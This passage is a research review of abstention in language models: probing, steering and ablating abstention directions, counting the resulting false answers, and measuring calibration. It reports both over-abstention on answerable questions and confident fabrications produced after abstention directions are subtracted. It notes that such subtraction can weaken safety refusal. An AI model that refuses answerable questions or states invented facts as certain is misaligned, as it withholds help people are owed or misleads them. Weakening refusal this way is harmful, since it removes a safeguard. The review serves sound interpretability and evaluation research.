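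The design of the probes makes such a difference likely. Both read tokens from the model's working, where the verdict may already be written down, which helps the verbalization probe. The researchers trained the knowledge probe on activations from all the prompts together, and each problem kept the same label whatever the prompt. Training therefore penalised any sensitivity to the warning, which partly explains the probe's stability. Another prompt, which named the likely flaw, appeared only with unsolvable problems, so the knowledge probe could have learned its wording.

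Steering is a stronger test of whether the model uses the directions. In Qwen3 4B, adding either direction or both throughout the working raised abstention on unsolvable problems, but it also raised abstention on solvable ones from about 1% to as much as 60–80%. When steering was limited to tokens where the knowledge probe gave a probability above 0.5 that the problem was unsolvable, abstention on solvable problems stayed low, and the model still abstained on many unsolvable problems it would otherwise have answered. Combining the directions worked best in Qwen3 4B, while the knowledge direction alone worked best in Qwen3 30B.

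This is the closest any of the three studies comes to repairing the failures, and it supports the view that useful information was present but ineffective. But the repair relies on an external rule, in which the probe's output determines where to intervene and the added vector then pushes the model towards abstaining. Its success therefore does not show that the model has its own weak connection between the information the probe reads and abstaining.

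In Gemma and Llama, probes showed that the same steering moved the activations along the intended directions, but abstention did not change at any steering strength. Xiros and colleagues conclude that these directions do not drive abstention in those two models. The two models in which steering worked also have the highest cosines, as expected if steering needs some existing overlap between the signal and the verdict. This could easily be a coincidence, since there are only four models and two are from the same family.

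### Is it fair to say that the model "knows"?

Du and Hu use "the model knows" to mean that a linear signal is present before the reply, and they state that the model may not use it. Nguyen and colleagues argue formally that the model has information about answerability. The margin is computed from the residual stream, so if the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance, the residual stream must contain that information.

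The argument is valid but establishes very little. The model computes its activations from the prompt, so by the same reasoning the prompt contains at least as much information about answerability as the activations do. Even a printed question about dividing by zero contains everything needed to recognise that it has no answer, so containing this information is not the same as knowing it. A probe shows that the model has also converted some of the information into a form that a weighted sum can extract. This matters when recognising that a question is unanswerable takes some reasoning, as with a missing step in MuSiQue, but much less when a few words in the question are enough to identify it.

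A stricter standard requires the model to be able to act on the distinction when it needs to. Xiros and colleagues found some evidence of this ability by adding warnings to their prompts. As the warnings became stronger, all the models abstained more on unsolvable problems, while abstention on solvable problems stayed low. If the warnings had only encouraged abstention, they should have affected both kinds of problem. The models could therefore tell many of the problems apart, but had not used that ability under the ordinary prompt. For those problems, it is reasonable to say that the model "knows", in the sense that it has an ability it does not always use.

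Inferring from a probe's score that a model recognised a problem is much less reasonable for a single reply than across many. On the licence-plate problem, the knowledge probe gave a modest positive score, and the paper says Llama internally recognised the contradiction but failed to say so. But the probe's AUROC is only 0.655, so the score is weak evidence of that. Llama's working also multiplies the choices for each letter and digit without mentioning that the conditions conflict.

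## What happens when an abstention direction is subtracted or removed

Weakening a model's abstention signal should produce both correct answers and fabrications on questions where the model had abstained. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many of each it produces.

### Counting the cost in false answers

Let N be the number of newly answered questions and w the share of them that the altered model answers wrongly. The cost of the change is

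cost = N × w

and the gain is the other N × (1 − w) answers, which are correct. Here is an invented example. A model declines 300 questions, and after someone ablates its abstention direction it answers all 300, 60 correctly and 240 falsely. Then w = 240/300 = 0.8 and the cost is 300 × 0.8 = 240 false answers, so each correct answer gained costs four false ones.

How bad that is depends on the use. If a false answer does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, the change pays only when N(1 − w) is greater than cNw, which means

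w < 1 / (1 + c)

If a false answer matters as much as a correct one, w has to be below one half. With w at 0.8, a false answer would have to matter less than a quarter as much as a correct one.

A fall in the abstention rate does not determine w or the increase in hallucination. In the example, the model answers all 300 questions it used to decline, and the rate would have fallen just as far if 240 of those answers had been right. The fall is also a net figure, so if the altered model answers 300 questions it used to decline and declines 50 it used to answer, abstentions fall by only 250. It also excludes any change in accuracy on questions the model answers both before and after the intervention, which may have turned right answers into wrong ones.

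No answer to a question about an invented thing can be true, so w = 1 and the increase in hallucination is N. A test made only of such questions measures this increase well but cannot detect any gain in correct answers.

### Pairs that differ in one slot

Itai and colleagues tested subtraction at every layer of a model for the three causes of abstention in the survey by Wen and colleagues: ambiguity, missing knowledge and human values (this last is safety refusal). They computed a separate direction for each cause from pairs of prompts that share a template and differ in one slot:

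| Cause | Calls for abstention | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
| Missing knowledge | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |
| Human values | Write a tutorial on how to pick a lock on a front door. | Write a tutorial on how to draft a weekly meal plan. |

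A large language model, Kimi K3, made each pair by taking a question from an existing dataset and replacing its decisive phrase with one of the opposite kind. For missing knowledge, the questions came from Natural Questions and the invented names from FictionalQA, a dataset about things that do not exist. Automatic filters and a second check by Kimi K3 left 767 missing-knowledge pairs. For each cause, 64 pairs were used to compute the direction and another 128 were used for the test.

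The shared template largely cancels differences in topic and phrasing, but the missing-knowledge direction can still reflect how familiar or plausible a name is, as well as any signal to decline. The test pairs come from the same procedure as the pairs used to compute the direction, so the study does not show how well the directions work on questions people actually ask.

### Subtraction and addition, layer by layer

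The main model was Qwen3-4B, mostly in the mode where it writes out its reasoning before answering. The researchers intervened at one layer at a time, with strengths of ±2, ±4, ±8, ±16 and ±32. The model replied to each question three times, with different random seeds, and a second language model judged whether each reply abstained. The researchers repeated the sweep on Llama 3.2 3B with smaller strengths, from 0.25 to 8, because the unscaled differences between means are about a tenth as long in that model.

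In some middle layers of Qwen, subtracting the missing-knowledge direction lowered abstention on questions about invented names. Adding it raised abstention on those questions and over-abstention on the matching questions about real names. The effect peaked at layer 19 of 36. Interventions in the early layers often broke the text, so the researchers excluded those layers from the analysis. Elsewhere the effects grew with strength up to 16, but at strength 32, more than a tenth of the replies collapsed in some settings. The paper plots the rates for each layer but gives no overall figure for how far subtraction lowers abstention.

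The control with random vectors had no effect, but it was run only once. The pattern across layers was nearly the same when Qwen answered without written reasoning, with an average correlation of 0.94 for the abstention rate and 0.93 for the over-abstention rate, so the effect does not depend on written reasoning.

Directions from unmatched datasets, such as FictionalQA questions contrasted with unrelated questions from Natural Questions, had smaller effects than matched directions for all three causes, whether added or subtracted. But the researchers tested both kinds of direction on matched pairs, which gives the matched directions an advantage.

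The judge scored whether Qwen abstained, not whether its answers were true. This hardly matters for measuring fabrications about invented names, where w is 1. Qwen declined very few of the answerable questions even before the intervention, so subtraction had almost no withheld answers to release. The experiment therefore shows that removing the signal produces fabrications, but it could not have shown a benefit even if there is one.

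### What the model writes after the subtraction

In one of the paper's before-and-after examples, the question is when the Eco Tough-Guys, an invented baseball team, last had a no-hitter (a game in which the opposing side never gets a hit). Before the intervention, Qwen's reasoning described the team as unrecognised, and its answer was that no reliable record existed. After the researchers subtracted the missing-knowledge direction at layer 19 with a strength of 16, the reasoning placed the team in the American Association and included a no-hitter on June 15, 2023, the date Qwen then gave as its answer.

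The model wrote in its reasoning that the team exists, rather than treating the team as unfamiliar and then guessing. If the direction controlled only the decision to decline, the reasoning might still have included doubts that the final answer did not reflect. The change fits the earlier prediction that a difference-in-means direction combines a signal to decline with a signal of unfamiliarity, so subtracting it also makes an unknown name look known.

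Familiarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the human-values direction had a similar effect. When Qwen invented an actress for Susie Trenton, its reasoning also called Trenton one of the film's main characters. That direction comes from pairs that contrast requests such as picking a lock and planning meals, which do not differ in whether a name is familiar. The two directions probably share something closer to doubt, or to a readiness to decline, than to recognition of names.

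Most of the printed hallucinations concern things that do not exist. An exception is a question about who edits the *Canberra Times*, a real newspaper. The unaltered model said it could not confirm the current editor without up-to-date data. With the missing-knowledge direction subtracted, it named Sarah Burt, whom the researchers describe as fictional, even though the question has a true answer that the model might have known. This is a single example that the researchers chose, so it is weak evidence.

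### Effects of one direction on another kind of abstention

Subtracting or adding the missing-knowledge direction also changed abstention rates for ambiguity and human values, and the human-values direction affected the rates for missing knowledge and ambiguity. The ambiguity direction had a more limited effect. It changed abstention on missing-knowledge questions but did not change safety refusal. With the ambiguity direction subtracted, Qwen attributed the national anthem of Pineworth, an invented country, to the novelist Stephen R. Donaldson.

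The cosines between the directions, each taken at the layer where it worked best, follow the same order:

| Pair of directions | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Missing knowledge and human values | 0.190 |
| Ambiguity and missing knowledge | 0.163 |
| Ambiguity and human values | 0.092 |

Two random directions in a 2,560-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even 0.092 is more than chance would produce. But the overlap is small. With a cosine of 0.19, subtracting 16 units of the human-values direction moves the activations by only about 3 units along the missing-knowledge direction. Either a shift of 3 units is enough to change some replies, or the two directions affect a common process in later layers that their cosine does not measure. Itai and colleagues conclude that the directions share a component, but they did not subtract the shared and separate parts independently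 to test whether the shared part causes the cross-effects.

Subtracting the missing-knowledge direction to correct over-abstention may also weaken safety refusal, as the researchers themselves warn.

### Suppressing abstention in models that watch video

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, ran a similar experiment on vision-language models, which take images or video along with text. They built 1,404 pairs of physics questions with a simulator. One item in each pair has an answer and the other does not, for one of three reasons:

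- A wall hides the outcome, as when a ball rolls out of sight.
- The video stops before a chaotic process settles, such as dice still tumbling.
- The video is complete but the question is impossible, such as one about the weight of the colour red.

The direction is again a difference in means, between unanswerable and answerable items. The researchers computed it on one set of items and applied it to another, at a single layer and at every token. They added it on answerable items to induce abstention and subtracted it on unanswerable ones to suppress abstention, with strengths up to 10 and 50 pairs for each of eight combinations. They also used two prompts. The ordinary one casts the model as part of a robot and asks for a final answer. The other adds an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the evidence is insufficient. These are the average abstention rates without steering and at strength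 10:

| Model | Prompt | Answerable items, direction added | Unanswerable items, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Ordinary | 0% → 1% | 10% → 4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Invites "I don't know" | 11% → 54% | 67% → 32% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Ordinary | 3% → 17% | 47% → 40% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Invites "I don't know" | 25% → 39% | 78% → 70% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B | Ordinary | 13% → 50% | 41% → 35% |
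| LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B | Invites "I don't know" | 16% → 50% | 52% → 34% |

Under the ordinary prompt, Pramono and colleagues could push Qwen towards answering but not towards abstaining. They describe this as a one-way gate on the model's output. They reject the simpler explanation that the ordinary prompt raises the threshold for abstention, because the same push has a large effect under the other prompt. But a high enough threshold would produce the same result, and they tested strengths only up to 10.

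The asymmetry does not hold across models. In LLaVA under the ordinary prompt, adding the direction raised abstention by 37 points, while subtracting it lowered abstention by 6. Gemma showed the same pattern, with a 14-point rise and a 7-point drop. The researchers therefore claim a full gate only for Qwen. In all three models, subtraction lowered abstention under both prompts, by 6 to 35 points.

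Those averages hide large differences between the combinations. In Qwen, under the prompt that invites "I don't know", subtraction had these effects on abstention:

| Direction computed from | Applied to | Strength 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden outcomes | Videos cut short | 76% | 36% | 12% | 0% |
| Impossible questions about the hidden-outcome scenes | Videos cut short | 76% | 54% | 22% | 4% |
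| Hidden outcomes | Impossible questions about the chaotic scenes | 90% | 76% | 74% | 60% |
| Videos cut short | Hidden outcomes | 46% | 44% | 42% | 40% |

The direction from hidden outcomes eliminated abstention on videos cut short, but most abstention on the impossible questions remained. A question about the weight of a colour makes no sense on its face, so the model may have another way of detecting such questions that does not depend on this direction. The last row is a rough control. A direction of the same length, from videos cut short, barely changed anything when applied to hidden outcomes, so a shift of that size in an arbitrary direction is not enough to suppress abstention. Random directions would have been a better control.

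As with invented names, nearly every answer that subtraction produces here is unsupported. A guess about which way a seesaw will tip could still be right by luck, but on unanswerable items the judges scored only whether the model abstained, so the experiment measures N, and w has to be inferred.

### Are any of the new answers true?

No published study seems to have subtracted or ablated an abstention direction and then counted how many of the newly answered questions the model got right. This is the main gap in the evidence on removal, though the searches for such a study were not exhaustive.

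Vicentino came fairly close to testing this by ablating 200 latents in Qwen3.6-27B and scoring the answers. But the reported totals do not show what happened to the questions the model had declined before the ablation. The model also lost all its correct answers, which suggests that the ablation damaged recall rather than removing an abstention signal.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) has the most suitable design. Sadeghi and Becker gave three chat models 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about real things of varying fame. The models abstained on 57% to 78% of the questions and answered 11% to 21% correctly. The researchers judged each reply as correct, wrong or an abstention before and after steering, and sampled five extra answers to each question to check whether the model could produce a correct one. However, they steered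 only towards abstention. Running the same experiment with the sign reversed would give both N and w.

The extra answers would also help identify questions that a model declined but could have answered, although five is a small number. If a model answers correctly with probability p each time, the probability that none of the five answers is correct is (1 − p)⁵. For p = 0.05 that is 77%, so most such questions would count as beyond the model's knowledge.

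*No Answer Needed* (2025) gives some idea of what w might be. It reports a direction that predicts, before a model replies, whether it will answer correctly. Questions to which a model replied "I don't know" consistently had lower components along this direction than questions it answered incorrectly. The model therefore seems least likely to get the declined questions right. If so, w should be higher than the error rate on the questions the model already answers.

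*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) provides evidence that w is below 1. In its experiments, models could answer "unsure", and when they did, the correct answer was often their second or third choice for the next token. Replacing "unsure" with the most probable informative token recovered a correct answer in what the paper calls a significant fraction of cases. This method chooses from the model's existing ranking, whereas subtracting a direction changes the activations that produce the ranking, so subtraction could recover fewer correct answers.

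Two models tested in *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to describe people, places and other things, illustrate the pessimistic case. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a description that matched the facts 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%, which leaves abstention rates of 31.2% and 2.5%. Gemma answered about 29 percentage points more often than Llama but was correct no more often. If removing abstention from Llama had the same result, w would be 1. But the models differ in much more than how readily they abstain, and they may have known different things.

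w probably also depends on how much of the direction the experimenter subtracts. A weak subtraction should first lead the model to answer the questions it was already closest to answering, which are presumably the ones it is most likely to get right. Stronger subtractions would lead it to answer questions it knows less and less about. Measuring w only at the strongest setting could therefore make removal look worse than mild subtraction would be, so a study should report w at several strengths.

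### Why removal can have little effect

Removing the unknown-entity direction from the weights of Gemma 2 2B sharply reduced abstention, but other removals have reduced it much less, including an ablation by Aaliyan described in a later section. A weak result does not show that the model lacks an abstention signal.

Several signals may each be able to trigger abstention. Suppose a model abstains when two signals add up to more than 1, and each signal is 1.5 on an unanswerable question and 0 on an answerable one. Removing either signal leaves 1.5, so the model still abstains. Adding 1.5 to either signal on an answerable question makes the model abstain as well. An experimenter who tested one direction at a time would find that each is sufficient for abstention but neither is necessary.

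Gemma 4 shows this pattern in a repeat of the video experiment. Adding the hidden-outcome direction to answerable items of the same kind raised abstention from 24% to 60%, but subtracting it from the unanswerable items lowered abstention only from 70% to 68%. Redundancy can also arise within a single direction, because a later layer may write back what was removed at an earlier one. Editing every weight matrix prevents this, which may partly explain why that edit worked in Gemma 2.

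The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer. It does nothing if the model has not yet computed the signal or if the components that use the signal have already read it. In Gemma 4, adding the direction at layer 35 raised abstention on answerable items from 24% to 57%, but adding it at layer 17 had no effect. The information was probably readable at layer 17 too, since a probe at layer 19 separated some answerable and unanswerable items with an AUROC of 0.96. In Qwen3-4B, activations for invented and real names were furthest apart, relative to their spread, at layer 23, four layers after the layer where steering worked best. The gap was also four layers for harmful and harmless requests. Choosing the layer that best separates the two classes could therefore miss the best place to intervene.

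Finally, a probe can find a direction that differs from the one the model uses, because training lets it use anything that improves its predictions. Suppose that unanswerable questions differ from answerable ones by 1 in the first coordinate of the activations and not at all in the second, and that the noise in the two coordinates has variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The best linear probe weights the coordinates by (1, −0.9), because subtracting the second cancels much of the noise in the first. If later layers use only the first coordinate, ablating the probe's direction removes just 55% of the difference in that coordinate, while ablating the difference-in-means direction, (1, 0), removes all of it.

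Sadeghi and Becker studied this by constructing a range of directions between the two extremes:

r ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how much the direction accounts for Σ. A very large λ gives the difference-in-means direction, and a smaller one gives a better probe. For truthfulness and sentiment in all three models, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best probe was. For truthfulness, when both directions had the same side effect on unrelated text, the best probe's direction changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference-in-means direction did.

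These experiments added directions and did not ablate them. For a third concept, whether the model can answer, the probe's direction steered about as well as the difference in means in two of the three models. The problem is therefore a good reason to distrust a weak effect from ablating a trained probe's direction. When ablating a difference-in-means direction has a weak effect, redundancy or the wrong layer is a more likely explanation.

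## What removal does to confidence and calibration

Removing a direction can make a model answer more questions for two reasons. The model may still distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, but require less confidence before answering. Or it may have lost the information it used to tell them apart. The abstention rate falls in both cases, but a stricter instruction might reverse the first change, whereas it can't restore the information lost in the second.

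### A lower bar or a lost signal

Signal detection theory, a standard tool for studying yes-or-no decisions, separates the two effects. Suppose a model computes one number for each question and answers if the number is above a threshold. The number is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 1.5 for known questions and 0 for unknown ones. With the threshold at 0.75, halfway between the means, the model answers 77% of known questions and 23% of unknown ones.

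Now suppose an ablation lowers the bar to −0.75. The model answers 99% of known questions and 77% of unknown ones, but the signal is the same as before. The AUROC is still

Φ(1.5/√2) = 0.86

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. If the ablation erases the signal instead, the AUROC falls to 0.5 and the model answers the same share of both kinds of question. In this table that share is 77%:

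| | Known questions answered | Unknown questions answered | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 77% | 23% | 0.86 |
| Lower bar | 99% | 77% | 0.86 |
| Lost signal | 77% | 77% | 0.5 |

Either way, abstention on the unknown questions drops from 77% to 23%. Only the known questions reveal the difference, so an experiment that uses nothing but invented names cannot detect it. With both rates, an experimenter can estimate the distance between the two means:

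d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of known answered) − Φ⁻¹(share of unknown answered)

This gives 0.75 − (−0.75) = 1.5 before the ablation, 2.25 − 0.75 = 1.5 with the lower bar, and 0 with the lost signal. The formula assumes normal distributions with equal spread. It can't be used if the ablated model answers everything, because both shares are then 100%.

To test whether removal does more than shift the threshold for answering, the experimenter needs a graded score, such as the margin between answering and abstaining, and its AUROC before and after removal. Nguyen and colleagues made this comparison for their commitment-promoting components and found that removing them lowered the margin's AUROC, so the effect was more than a threshold shift.

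### Calibration error and selective accuracy

AUROC measures only whether right answers rank above wrong ones. Calibration is about the size of the probabilities, and the usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The experimenter sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

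ECE = Σ (nᵦ/n) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

where nᵦ is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. For example, suppose a model gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 80% are right, and 40 answers with a confidence of 0.6, of which 45% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is no higher on right answers than on wrong ones. For example, a model that is right half the time and always has a confidence of 0.5 has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. An ablation could therefore erase the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers and leave the ECE unchanged, or even improve it. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), depends on both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Can Language Models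 Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a better Brier score is therefore not in itself evidence of better calibration.

Selective accuracy is the share of given answers that are right, and coverage is the share of questions answered. Suppose half the questions in the signal example are known, and the model is right on every known question it answers and wrong on every unknown one. Before the ablation, coverage is 50% and selective accuracy is 77%. Lowering the bar raises coverage to 88% and reduces selective accuracy to 56%, even though the signal is intact. A fair comparison therefore holds coverage fixed. If the experimenter brings coverage back to 50%, selective accuracy returns to 77% with the lower bar but stays at 50% with the lost signal.

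### Calibrated probabilities with overconfident wording

Confidence can also mean how certain a model's words sound, which may not match its token probabilities. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

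A model with no information about a person's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. These probabilities are well calibrated, because over many such people each date is right about once in 365 times. But if the model states one date without qualification, a reader will take the answer as close to certain. Subtracting an abstention direction could replace "I don't know" with such an answer without changing the relative probabilities of the dates. An experimenter who measured only those probabilities would find calibration intact, even though the replies had become badly overconfident.

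Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining pushes models towards this combination. A well-trained base model should be roughly calibrated, because if scaling its probabilities up or down would make it predict text better, training has not finished. But a calibrated base model must make errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. They reprint a chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

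### Confidence measured with no option to abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how confidence relates to abstention. It has four phases and covers GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The questions are hard factual ones from SimpleQA, and a language model generated three wrong options for each.

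In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options, and their confidence was the probability of the option they chose, measured before abstention could influence it. The raw probabilities were much too high, with ECEs of 0.24 to 0.39. The researchers corrected them with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant (4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek) before converting the logits to probabilities. For example, if there were two options with logits 4 apart, dividing by 4.1 would lower the higher probability from 98% to 73%. The researchers fitted the constants on 1,000 separate questions, and the ECE on the 1,000 test questions fell to between 0.03 and 0.11.

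The AUROC of this confidence for separating right from wrong answers was 0.63 to 0.75 on the test questions, compared with 0.81 to 0.90 on the calibration questions. That gap is surprisingly large for two samples from the same dataset, and the lower figures are safer to rely on.

The second phase repeated the test questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Every question had a correct answer, but the prompt warned that some might not and urged caution. The models may therefore have abstained on some questions because they judged all four answers to be wrong.

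To see how abstention depended on confidence, the researchers fitted a logistic regression for each model. For Gemma it was

log-odds of abstaining = 2.692 − 5.575 × confidence − 0.837 × ease

where ease is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got the question right. At the average ease of 0.66, the log-odds are zero at a confidence of 0.384. Gemma was therefore equally likely to answer or abstain at 38.4%, which the researchers call its implicit threshold. The selective accuracies in this table follow from the reported counts of right and wrong answers:

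| Model | Accuracy with no abstention option | Abstention with the option | Selective accuracy with the option | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74.2% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 67.5% |

The GPT-4o threshold is doubtful. The printed coefficients for a fit on confidence alone give a threshold of 2.746/4.871, or 56%. Adding difficulty barely improved that fit, so it should not have moved the threshold by 20 points. The coefficients for the other three models reproduce their thresholds.

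Confidence predicted abstention far better than the other factors tested. In GPT-4o, its standardised effect was about ten times that of question difficulty, how easily a search could find relevant text, or any measure of the question's wording and topic. But confidence alone left much unexplained. Its pseudo-R² was 0.106, where 0 is no better than always predicting the average abstention rate and 1 is perfect.

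Gemma's activations just before the answer, recorded when it had no option to abstain, predicted which questions it would later abstain on. The AUROC was 0.77 even after the researchers accounted for two measures of confidence. They leave open what information the activations carry beyond confidence. A separate abstention signal is a reasonable candidate, since a probe for whether the answer was correct added nothing (0.51).

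For the second measure, verbal confidence, each model rated its own answer in a separate step, on a ten-point scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, were worse than the scaled probabilities at separating right from wrong answers, and the correlation between the two measures was only 0.32 to 0.43. Yet the ratings improved the prediction of abstention in all four models. A model's stated confidence is therefore partly separate from the confidence its probabilities imply, even before any intervention, so an ablation could change one without the other.

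### Steering confidence in Gemma

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues intervened on Gemma's activations. They chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. On 25 of them, Gemma had given the best real option a far higher probability than abstaining, and on the other 25 it had not. The difference between the two groups' mean activations gave a "high-confidence" direction. They added or subtracted this direction on 500 other questions, scaled to at most 6% of the length of the residual-stream vector.

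Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, abstention was 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Selective accuracy was 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme and 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme.

Correct answers rose from 19.8% of all questions (33.5% answered × 59.2% correct) to 49.9% (93% × 53.7%). About half of the added answers were therefore right, compared with the quarter expected from guessing among four options. This is a net figure and does not track individual questions from abstention to answer. Free-form questions would probably yield fewer correct answers because they offer no options to choose from.

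The results don't settle whether steering only changed the confidence threshold at which Gemma answered. At the high-confidence end, Gemma was nearly as accurate as when it had to answer everything (53.7% against 55.1%), so steering did little harm to its knowledge. At the low-confidence end, its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2%. The normal model from the signal example predicts about 67% if Gemma had instead ranked the questions by its first-phase confidence, with an AUROC of 0.63, and answered only the top third. With roughly 170 answered questions, the difference is about two standard errors, which is only weak evidence that steering made Gemma abstain less selectively than a higher threshold would.

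The researchers addressed the same question with a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes it might take. One route was a shift in confidence, defined as the change in the highest probability among the real options minus the change in the probability of abstaining. The other was a change in policy, meaning a different chance of abstaining at the same level of confidence. For each route, they multiplied the effect of steering on the mediator by the mediator's effect on the log-odds of abstaining:

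| Route | Steering → mediator | Mediator → abstention | Product | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence shift | 0.11 | −5.15 | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Policy change | −0.0038 | 56.6 | −0.22 | 26.2% |

The total effect was −0.82 per unit of steering strength, and a direct effect of −0.32 remained. The parts don't add up exactly to the total because the model is logistic. Controlling for difficulty raised confidence's share slightly, to 71.0%.

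Kumaran and colleagues conclude that steering works mainly by changing confidence and leaves the decision policy largely unchanged. Their definition of the confidence shift weakens this conclusion. Gemma always gave the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every real option. The confidence shift is the change in the difference between the probability of the top real option and that of abstaining, so it would account for much of the effect even if steering had only made abstaining less probable. A cleaner test would apply the direction to the first-phase prompt, which has no abstention option, and measure whether confidence in the answers still changes.

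### How to test an ablated model

No published study appears to have measured calibration both before and after ablating an abstention direction, though one may exist. The four-phase study steered activations without ablating anything, and its steering results cover average confidence, abstention and accuracy but not ECE or AUROC.

Its methods would suit such a study. An experimenter could give the original and ablated models the same four-option questions, with no way to abstain, and compare their ECE and AUROC. Both should stay the same if the ablation only makes the model more willing to answer, but AUROC should fall if it removes the model's uncertainty signal, unless the model's confidence in its answers comes from a separate source. The experimenter should keep the temperature constant fitted to the original model, because refitting it after the ablation would hide any new overconfidence.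 A second judge would also need to rate how certain the free-form replies sound, to catch changes in wording that the probabilities don't reflect.

The fourth phase provides a way to move the threshold for answering back. Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only if they were more than T% confident, with T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. All four models abstained more as T rose, and first-phase confidence still predicted abstention. If an ablated model has kept its confidence signal, it should also abstain more as T rises, and the answers it does give should become more accurate. If it has lost the signal, it might still abstain more, but on arbitrary questions.

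The models followed these instructions only loosely, so an ablated model needs to be compared with the unaltered one. At a confidence of 80%, a model that followed them exactly would switch from answering to abstaining at T = 80. At that confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a T of about 46, Gemma at 53.5, Qwen at 67.1 and DeepSeek at 75.7. Raising T by 10 points increased GPT-4o's selective accuracy by only about 1.1 points. Gemma hardly responded to the original wording, but with 13 of 20 paraphrases it abstained more than 80% of the time at T = 100, and the researchers used the paraphrase with the highest rate. An ablated model that doesn't respond to one wording may therefore still have the signal.

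### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Training and testing can make a model more willing to guess even when no one edits its activations. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive later training largely because most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

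They propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining scores zero. An answer with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t). Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the paper prints 2, evidently a slip). An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and one with an 80% chance has 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. Ordinary grading corresponds to t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

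The grading rule can decide whether removing an abstention direction looks like an improvement. In the signal example, with 100 known and 100 unknown questions, lowering the bar changes the score as follows:

| Penalty for an error | Bar at 0.75 | Bar at −0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (t = 0) | 77 | 99 |
| 1 (t = 0.5) | 77 − 23 = 54 | 99 − 77 = 22 |
| 3 (t = 0.75) | 77 − 69 = 8 | 99 − 231 = −132 |

An ordinary benchmark would report a gain of 22 points for a model that fabricates more than three times as often.

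Kalai and colleagues use "behavioural calibration" to mean that, for any stated target, a model answers exactly when its chance of being right is above that target. An auditor can check this from accuracy and error rates at several targets, without access to the model's probabilities. The argument about scores is mathematically sound, but it shows only that an incentive exists. Only empirical work can show how much of a given model's hallucination comes from grading and how much from a weak signal. A version of the work appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

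### How often models abstain

*AbstentionBench* is still the broadest test, with 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Abstention recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters differed little on average. Two models trained for reasoning abstained an average of 24% less than their ordinary counterparts, and allowing longer reasoning generally lowered abstention further. A carefully written system prompt raised abstention, so at least part of the problem was a threshold for abstaining that instructions could change. The models tested include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now several generations old, so the figures may not hold for the strongest current systems.

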